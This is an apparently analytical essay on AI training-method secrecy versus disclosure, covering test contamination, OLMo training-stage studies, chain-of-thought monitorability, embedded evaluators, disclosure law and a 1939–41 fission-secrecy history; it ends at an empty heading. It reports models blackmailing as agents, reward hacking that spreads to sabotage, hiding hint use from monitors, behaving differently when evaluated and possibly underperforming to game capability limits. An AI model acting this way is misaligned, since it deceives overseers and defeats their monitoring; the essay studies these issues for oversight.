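A good score on a safety test means less if the training data contained the test. Test authors often put a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Anthropic says in its risk update that it uses these strings to exclude public alignment tests, and that it didn't build near-copies of any alignment test for training. But filtering for these strings misses discussions of a test that don't include the string.

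In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. This training could increase or decrease how often a model reward hacked, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

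Outsiders can avoid much of the problem without any disclosure from the developer by writing new tests and keeping them private, as CAISI did with some of its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, a private test doesn't show whether the developer trained on similar situations. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining access it shouldn't have or for taking destructive shortcuts. It says it deliberately made these tasks unlike its own tests, but outsiders have to take its word for this. If the tasks had been similar, the model might have learned to behave well only in situations that resembled a test.

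Researchers can check much more when a developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output. Outsiders can't search Anthropic's data this way and know only roughly what it contains. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much developers disclose, gave the company a 0 for naming the main sources of user data in its training.

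### Which stage of training caused a behaviour

The right fix for a bad behaviour depends on its cause. Anthropic believes that its models' tendency to blackmail people when acting as agents came from pretraining, and that later training didn't suppress it enough. The company took several months to develop a remedy, which used data very unlike the blackmail test. If a faulty reinforcement learning task had been the cause, Anthropic could have repaired or removed the task. An outsider testing the finished model would see the same blackmail in either case.

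The Allen Institute also publishes the weights OLMo 3 had after each stage of training. After pretraining, the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check.

Researchers can use these saved weights to see how a model's response to safety tests can change during training. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 before and after all the later training stages, using 20 prompts. The pretrained model refused 11 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation than when it mentioned real deployment. Later training reversed this pattern by raising refusals 34 points when the prompt mentioned an evaluation and 19 points when it mentioned deployment.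 A researcher who tested only the finished model could find the difference in refusals but couldn't tell which part of training had produced it.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports how well OLMo 3 judges sources, with about 7,680 trials at each training stage. On the study's own scale, the model's ability to distinguish coherent from incoherent descriptions of research methods rose from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Its ability to recognise fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. This weakness was therefore already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely reduced it.

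Two studies examined OLMo 3's explanations of its own behaviour. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) used 100 difficult questions with hints planted in them. The model was most open about using the hints after supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, it followed them less often but concealed them more. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that OLMo 3's explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour as post-training went on. These findings are compatible because a model can explain itself better in general and still hide its use of a hint. Both papers warn that their results may apply only to OLMo.

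Developers can do the same research on their own models and publish the results without releasing the weights. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more reinforcement learning and measured how often its reasoning acknowledged a hint it had used. The rate at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively. The results showed that more of this training wouldn't solve the problem, while giving rivals little help in building a better model.

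### Whether findings apply to current models

Fully open models can replace frontier models in research only if the two behave alike. The OLMo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion weights, and outsiders can't tell how closely the training of these models resembles that of a leading company's models.

A finding can also become outdated within months. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that reasoning models struggle to deliberately reshape their chain of thought, which suggested they would have trouble deceiving a monitor. In September, as Davies and Bearman recount, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at reshaping its chain of thought than two earlier OpenAI models, and that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. But Google DeepMind found no increase in this ability in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

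The difference may come from Astra's architecture. Press reports suggested that the model is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this. If researchers knew the architecture was responsible, they could work out which other models the earlier finding still applies to.

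Withholding training methods can also slow research on preventing bad behaviour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many training techniques to keep a model's reasoning readable but tested few of them. A technique that works on an open model might fail in a training run with far more reinforcement learning. If a developer discovers this and doesn't publish it, outsiders may spend months improving a technique that doesn't work in the frontier training runs where it is needed.

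Some of the best evidence comes from research that only a developer can do. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, taught a pretrained model about reward hacking and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to reward hack, as they expected, but it also cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. The British team later reproduced part of this work with open models, which is how they noticed the effect of the KL penalty. Anthropic has said that its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, and that the results may not hold for the much more capable Mythos Preview. Researchers who know the full training method still face the problem of applying old findings to new models, but they can see more clearly what has changed.

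### Too few people checking

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) makes a broader case against secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task) to hide it for months while using it to speed up research. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

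Kokotajlo distinguishes flaws that make a system try to hide them from flaws that don't. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single flaw of the first kind could be catastrophic. He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such flaws.

More reviewers help only if they can see the evidence of a flaw. Suppose each reviewer who can see it independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Thirty reviewers would find it 26 per cent of the time, and 300 would find it 95 per cent of the time. But if the evidence is in training records that none of them can see, as it was for the 8 per cent error at Anthropic, having ten times as many reviewers makes no difference.

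Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies have built. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a better argument against hiding a system's existence than against hiding a training method, since a government may know what a system can do without knowing how to build it.

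His proposals are consistent with withholding methods. He wants developers to publish the scores of their internal models and a public argument for why the models are safe, to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and to let employees criticise the company's safety claims in public. He doesn't ask developers to publish their training methods, and he would keep the weights from terrorists.

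Commenters on the post objected that these measures would still help competitors by attracting investment, making distillation easier and showing which lines of research work. If careful companies disclose more than reckless ones, information also flows mainly from the careful to the reckless. A reply to Kokotajlo argues that openness wouldn't prevent a concentration of power, because power would belong to whoever sets the AI's goals. If the developer told the government, that person might be the president. The objection about helping competitors matters most for a training method, and it is weakest where a disclosure concerns errors and test results.

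### Safety research that companies don't publish

A company can withhold its capabilities research and still publish its safety research, but *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects accounts from current and former staff, finds that some safety research stays internal too. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of its work relevant to extreme risks was published. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

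The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The article doesn't show how many of the delayed papers were about safety. Two Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

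The post's explanation for some of this silence is conjecture, as its author acknowledges. Companies might keep safety techniques secret so they can advertise the only safe model or be the first to comply with a new law. They might also hide a technique that is too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. As evidence from another industry, the post cites a 2025 study in which people working on self-driving cars described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But the author says ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work at AI companies.

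Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their safety research they publish. They publish some of it quickly and informally, for example on OpenAI's alignment research blog. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their mistakes with models' reasoning. These examples show that a company can keep its training methods secret and still report a safety problem in some detail.

### Safety work that also improves capability

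Publishing safety research can also spread capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models behave as people want. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that RLHF also made language-model chatbots possible, which brought in money that companies spent on more capable models.

RLHF did little for GPT-4's exam scores, so a developer that looked only at such tests would have concluded that publishing it was harmless. But RLHF trains models to follow instructions, and people find such models much more useful, and so worth paying for, than models that merely continue a text. Later methods also use many of the same techniques. Much the same procedure teaches a model to program if a program that checks code, rather than a person, scores the model's answers. A rival that had learned to run RLHF at scale therefore already had part of what it needed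 to train a reasoning model.

It is still unclear whether publishing RLHF was a mistake. Without it, other developers might have sold models that were harder to control, or found a similar technique soon afterwards. The post cites a 2023 review in which Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, writes that its overall effect is hard to judge.

In the earlier example of ten developers, the chance that at least one proceeds without adequate safeguards is 40 per cent. If a published safety technique reduces each developer's chance from 5 to 4 per cent, the combined chance falls to 34 per cent. But if the technique also makes models more profitable and attracts two more developers, the combined chance rises to 39 per cent, and with three more it reaches 41 per cent. A safety technique is therefore safest to publish when existing developers will adopt it and it does little to help new ones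 compete.

### What safety researchers need to know

Davies and Bearman list 21 things developers could disclose about whether outsiders can rely on a model's reasoning. They score each from 1 to 5 on several measures, three of which appear below. The scores reflect the judgment of a few researchers, and the scale defines only 1 and 5.

| Disclosure | How informative it is | How well outsiders could verify it | How likely developers are to agree |
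|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the full reasoning | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| How faithful the reasoning was before and after post-training | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Basic architecture | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Set-up of reinforcement learning tasks | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether training put pressure on the reasoning | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Whether training put pressure on the model's reasoning is one of the most informative facts on the list and one of the hardest to verify. A developer should therefore report what its graders could see, how much of the training this affected, and how it checked. A rival could do little with this information. Test results from before and after each stage of training are also valuable to researchers and reveal little about the method. Researchers would also benefit from an account of how the developer kept tests out of its data.

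Three other details help safety researchers but are more useful to rivals: whether the architecture lets the model reason without writing its reasoning down, how the reinforcement learning tasks work, and how much reinforcement learning the developer used. Evaluators inside the company could examine these without publishing them. Full access to the model's reasoning is also risky, because rivals could use it for distillation.

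Safety researchers can usually do without the exact mix of training text, the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy, and the settings that make pretraining cheaper. They rarely need to know the total compute, though outsiders often misjudge it. Withholding a method that only cuts the cost of pretraining therefore does little harm to safety research. Withholding a new architecture or reinforcement learning method can do much more harm, because the new method may affect whether monitors still work and earlier safety findings still hold. Developers can't always tell in advance which details matter to safety research. For example, few people would have guessed that a KL penalty might affect whether a model's reasoning is honest.

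## Choices between full publication and secrecy

A developer that decides not to publish a training method must still decide what else to share, with whom and when. It can publish the method a year later, describe what its model can do, or open its records to an evaluator who publishes only conclusions. All of these help rivals less than immediate publication would, though they sometimes reveal more than the developer intends.

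### Publishing after a delay

Delaying publication keeps a method from rivals while it is most useful to them, and outside researchers still get it eventually. Google DeepMind's embargo on some of its papers lasted six months. Whether six months is long enough depends on how soon rivals would get the method anyway. Suppose they have an even chance of getting it in any three-month period, which roughly fits the earlier central guess for how long secrecy delays them. An embargo of *T* months then gives 1 − 2^(−*T*/3) of the protection of permanent secrecy, which is 75 per cent for six months and 94 per cent for a year. On these numbers, a developer that withholds a method for more than a year gains very little extra time over its rivals, and safety researchers still can't see the method.

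The tradeoff is different for a method that leaves no trace in the finished model. A cheaper way to run pretraining might stay secret for years, and publishing it on a fixed date would reveal it while it was still valuable. A developer could instead set a date to reconsider whether to withhold it.

Safety findings are poorly suited to any embargo because they go out of date. The March 2026 finding that models struggle to reshape their reasoning needed qualification by September, so it would already have been misleading if its publication had been delayed six months.

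### Review before publication

Someone has to decide which papers to delay. In 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication, and a majority of the researchers surveyed in 2019 supported the idea, but it did not lead to a binding scheme. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to describe the wider effects of their work, and in 2021 it made the question part of a checklist. Authors assessed their own work, and many had already posted their papers online.

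Frontier developers had stopped submitting training methods to conferences by the time some were arguably worth reviewing. The remaining review happens inside companies, as at Google DeepMind. Internal reviewers understand the work, but they answer to an employer with sales to protect, and outsiders never learn what they turned down. Most people who could judge a frontier training method for an outside panel work for a developer that would like to have it.

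### Publishing facts without the recipe

A developer can also publish selected facts about a model immediately and keep the training method secret. The facts that safety researchers need most, such as whether graders could see the model's reasoning, are of little use to a rival.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) applies this approach to models that a company uses for its own research. The proposal covers any model that helps shape the developer's research or infrastructure, for example by writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. This includes models sold to the public if staff use them this way.

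The proposal consists of 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, a developer would say how its internal models relate to its public ones, how long the internal models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. It would also say which uses it prohibits and roughly how many employees have access. None of the questions is about how the developer trained the model.

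Some answers would still help competitors. Saying that an internal model belongs to a new family may reveal a large pretraining run well before release. Disclosing a sharp shift of compute towards internal use could prompt rivals to speed up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give summaries or normalised figures to the public and the details to regulators or auditors. A developer could tell auditors about a new model family first and announce it publicly after a short delay.

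They think this deals with most of the risk, but they offer no test of what a skilled competitor could work out from the summaries. They also accept that a company may fear for its reputation if it admits that its models work with little supervision. Companies therefore have the most reason to be vague about how little they supervise their models, which is where a clear answer would matter most.

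### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more about training than any Californian rule does, but mostly to officials. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the number of weights, the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for those choices. They must also record where the data came from, how they selected it and how much compute they used. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation and must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers must give the public a summary of the training content.

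Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each of the most capable models. The report outlines the training method and, as Charnock and colleagues note, how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

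California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to disclose training methods. They must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level public summary of training data.

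SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so the duty to report on each new frontier model may not apply to them. A method that saves compute can therefore keep a model below the law's threshold.

Neither jurisdiction requires developers to publish their methods. The European approach does allow officials to examine a method and possibly notice a danger, if the AI Office asks for the file and has staff who can understand it.

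### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, leading developers have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

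Access during training matters because some dangers appear before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it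 doesn't reveal what was removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors with narrower tasks. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in fixed categories, including architecture |
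| METR | OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | Redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

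According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Among other questions, they will study whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls. They will have access to training data and saved versions of models, which outside researchers would also need to study this question. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions.

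The six-week assessment described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more restricted. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can publish results only about released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme is valuable but falls short of what Altman promised in September.

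### What the public learns from a private assessment

An evaluator can add to what a company publishes, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

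Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The review gave the public a useful correction without revealing to rivals how Anthropic trains its models.

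Readers still have to trust METR. For this work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to send the unredacted report or the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Legislators deciding whether to regulate automated research therefore have METR's conclusion but much less of the evidence than METR had.

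Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners can apply settled rules about capital and lending, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The people most likely to spot a mistake in METR's reasoning may be outside researchers who can't see the data.

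Evaluators could also spread methods themselves. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff may learn things at one company that the other would like to know. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce this risk.

Pooling evidence from several companies protects each of them a little more, because a pooled report can describe a practice without identifying the company behind it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their best internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved what could be made public, and METR then published one report on all of them. But if each company can withhold facts that reflect badly on it, the pooled report may be too favourable.

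### A shared yardstick for capability

Developers could instead report how capable their models are on a common scale. This reveals little about methods, and rivals who can see one another's progress may find it easier to slow down together. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the scale.

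Developers can forecast perplexity from small training runs, so a company could tell before a large run whether the model was likely to cross a limit.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable. For example, a limit on perplexity would have applied equally to GPT-4o and o1, although o1 is much more capable.

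Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A developer close to a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, and could leave out training text that resembles the test. Even without gaming, the figures may not be comparable, because models divide text into tokens of different lengths. A model with a perplexity of 8 on tokens of four characters would have a perplexity of 8^(5/4), or about 13.5, on tokens of five characters if it predicted the text equally well. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would solve that problem, but it wouldn't stop developers from making their models underperform deliberately.

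Kaplan also warned that limits on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep improving its model this way without changing its pretraining loss. The limits would be bad for safety overall if they led developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. A broad set of private benchmarks would detect these gains, although a model could underperform on those too.

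### What an announcement gives away

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to announce a discovery without helping anyone repeat it. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

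A rival could learn from this that there is something to find, that current AI models can find it, and that it shouldn't look in the newer standards. Others then narrowed the search further. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026), the Financial Times ruled out a break of one widely used standard.

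A hypothetical example shows how much such hints can help a rival. Suppose the rival could search ten families of algorithms and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them has a weakness its models could find. Searching any one family then has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If announcements convince the rival that the weakness exists and rule out five families, the chance for each remaining family rises to 20 per cent, 40 times as high. Knowing that the weakness exists raises the chance by a factor of 20, and ruling out half the families doubles it. News of what GPT-3 could do helped rival developers in a similar way.

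The companies still had a good reason to speak, because people who run computer systems can replace vulnerable algorithms but need to be told to hurry. Both companies said they would finish their own switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Announcing a training method usually gives nobody a comparable chance to protect themselves. A developer that wants to keep such a method secret should therefore avoid announcing that it has one, especially if the idea is easy to rediscover.

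### Sharing between laboratories

A developer could also share a method privately with a few other laboratories. This keeps it from the least careful developers but gives it to the close competitors who can use it soonest. Sharing makes more sense for safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's released models and published the results without either revealing its training methods. A company that discovers its reinforcement learning graders could see a model's reasoning can warn others to check for the same error without describing its training tasks.

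Sharing capabilities could be worthwhile if the recipient gives up something dangerous in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states. Research benefits each state along the way, but some discoveries turn out to harm both once deployed. The first state to reach a transformative form of AI also wins a large prize. Progress is partly random, and the leader can share discoveries at any point. In the paper's bargain, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

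Promises to pay the laggard not to race are hard to keep in this model. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that technology-sharing deals can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

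When the rewards for winning are high, the gap between the leader and the laggard must be neither too small nor too large. A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how both limits can arise. Being first is worth 100, and a laggard that races has a chance *q* of winning. The laggard also gains 5 from ordinary advances along the way, and its racing causes accidents that reduce the leader's payoff by 2. If the laggard stops, it receives technology worth 30 from the leader, and sharing this technology reduces the leader's payoff by 10.

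The laggard accepts the deal if 30 is at least 100*q* + 5, so a laggard whose chance *q* is above 25 per cent would rather race. The leader offers the deal only if 100*q* + 2 is at least 10, so a laggard whose chance is below 8 per cent isn't enough of a threat to get an offer. If ordinary advances are worth little, though, the leader may be able to persuade even a laggard that is far behind to stay out.

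The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though they also credit causes other than the treaty, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. Critics worry that the civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons.

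That worry is greater for training methods, because the same reinforcement learning method may improve a model at both medicine and hacking. A leader would have to choose methods that help mainly with the permitted uses, or share only what it had discovered before an agreed date. Stafford and Trager suggest the second option, which amounts to delayed publication for a single recipient. Nobody has estimated whether a Chinese developer four to eight months behind is at the right distance for such a deal. A company could hardly make one without its government's involvement.

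## A completed case: physicists and nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

The AI cases are too recent for anyone to know how they will end, but an older case in nuclear physics is over. Starting in 1939, a few physicists tried to keep their results from Nazi Germany, and historians can now read both sides' records.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, which might make a power station or a bomb possible.

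### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected he wanted the patent for the money. AI companies that cite safety are now also suspected of being motivated by money.

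When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

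On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them.

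A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons released per fission, which was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to secure credit for their discoveries, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed.

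Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power much closer. They needed the credit to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, or that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. "My opinion is to publish now," he cabled. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

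The paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Katja Grace examined the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to draw lessons for AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Joliot's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

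Withholding the result might have delayed those programmes by some months. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so a pact between them would have kept the number of neutrons released per fission out of print. German physicists already knew that fission releases neutrons and could have measured the number themselves. Still, a delay of just over four months would have been enough to reach September, when war broke out and French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission anyway.

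### The American review committee

American physicists went on publishing, but Szilard held back his February 1940 paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. The government's uranium committee would do nothing about secrecy. At its April meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of the metal, into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and he delayed the paper at Szilard's request. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the same process but failed to see its connection with fission. A rule that leaves each author to judge the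 danger of a result will miss cases like this.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had meanwhile joined a National Research Council committee on publications. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to his group, which would approve the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research. When researchers at the University of California later discovered plutonium, they too submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

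Breit's scheme was close to the one Joliot had rejected, but France was now falling. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit also had the backing of an official committee, while Szilard had been unemployed. The scheme was easy to enforce because nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office.

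### The graphite measurements

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, worked better, but at the start of the war a Norwegian plant was making only about 20 litres a year.

Physicists express absorption as a cross section, which is in effect the size of the target a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns (1 barn is 10^−24 square centimetres). In these experiments carbon's cross section is about 3 millibarns, and boron's is roughly 200,000 times as large. One boron atom per million carbon atoms therefore raises the absorption of graphite by about a fifth, and seven boron atoms per million more than double it.

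In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for use in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. He kept it secret only when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

Werner Heisenberg had already arrived at 3.0 millibarns by theory, in a report to the German army of December 1939. A colleague calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure exceeded 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested this with a sphere of graphite 110 centimetres across, made by Siemens. They measured the diffusion length *L*, which indicates how far neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. The absorption cross section is then

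*σ*ₐ = 1 / (3*N*²*σ*ₛ*L*²),

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit volume and *σ*ₛ is the cross section for scattering. Heisenberg's value implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. They measured 36, which meant that the graphite absorbed about three times as much as he had predicted.

To see whether impurities were responsible, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. It absorbed too little to explain the difference, so they attributed 7.5 ± 1 millibarns of absorption to the carbon itself and concluded that it was hardly usable. But much of the boron had escaped during burning, by a process that nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

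Fermi had run the same ash test on American graphite about two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed that it was escaping as vapour. That April in Germany, Wilhelm Hanle suggested much the same explanation, and later measured about seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite. Neither side could read the other's work, yet they went through nearly the same steps at nearly the same time, so secrecy did little to stop an equally skilled rival already asking the same question.

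### Whether secrecy led Germany to heavy water

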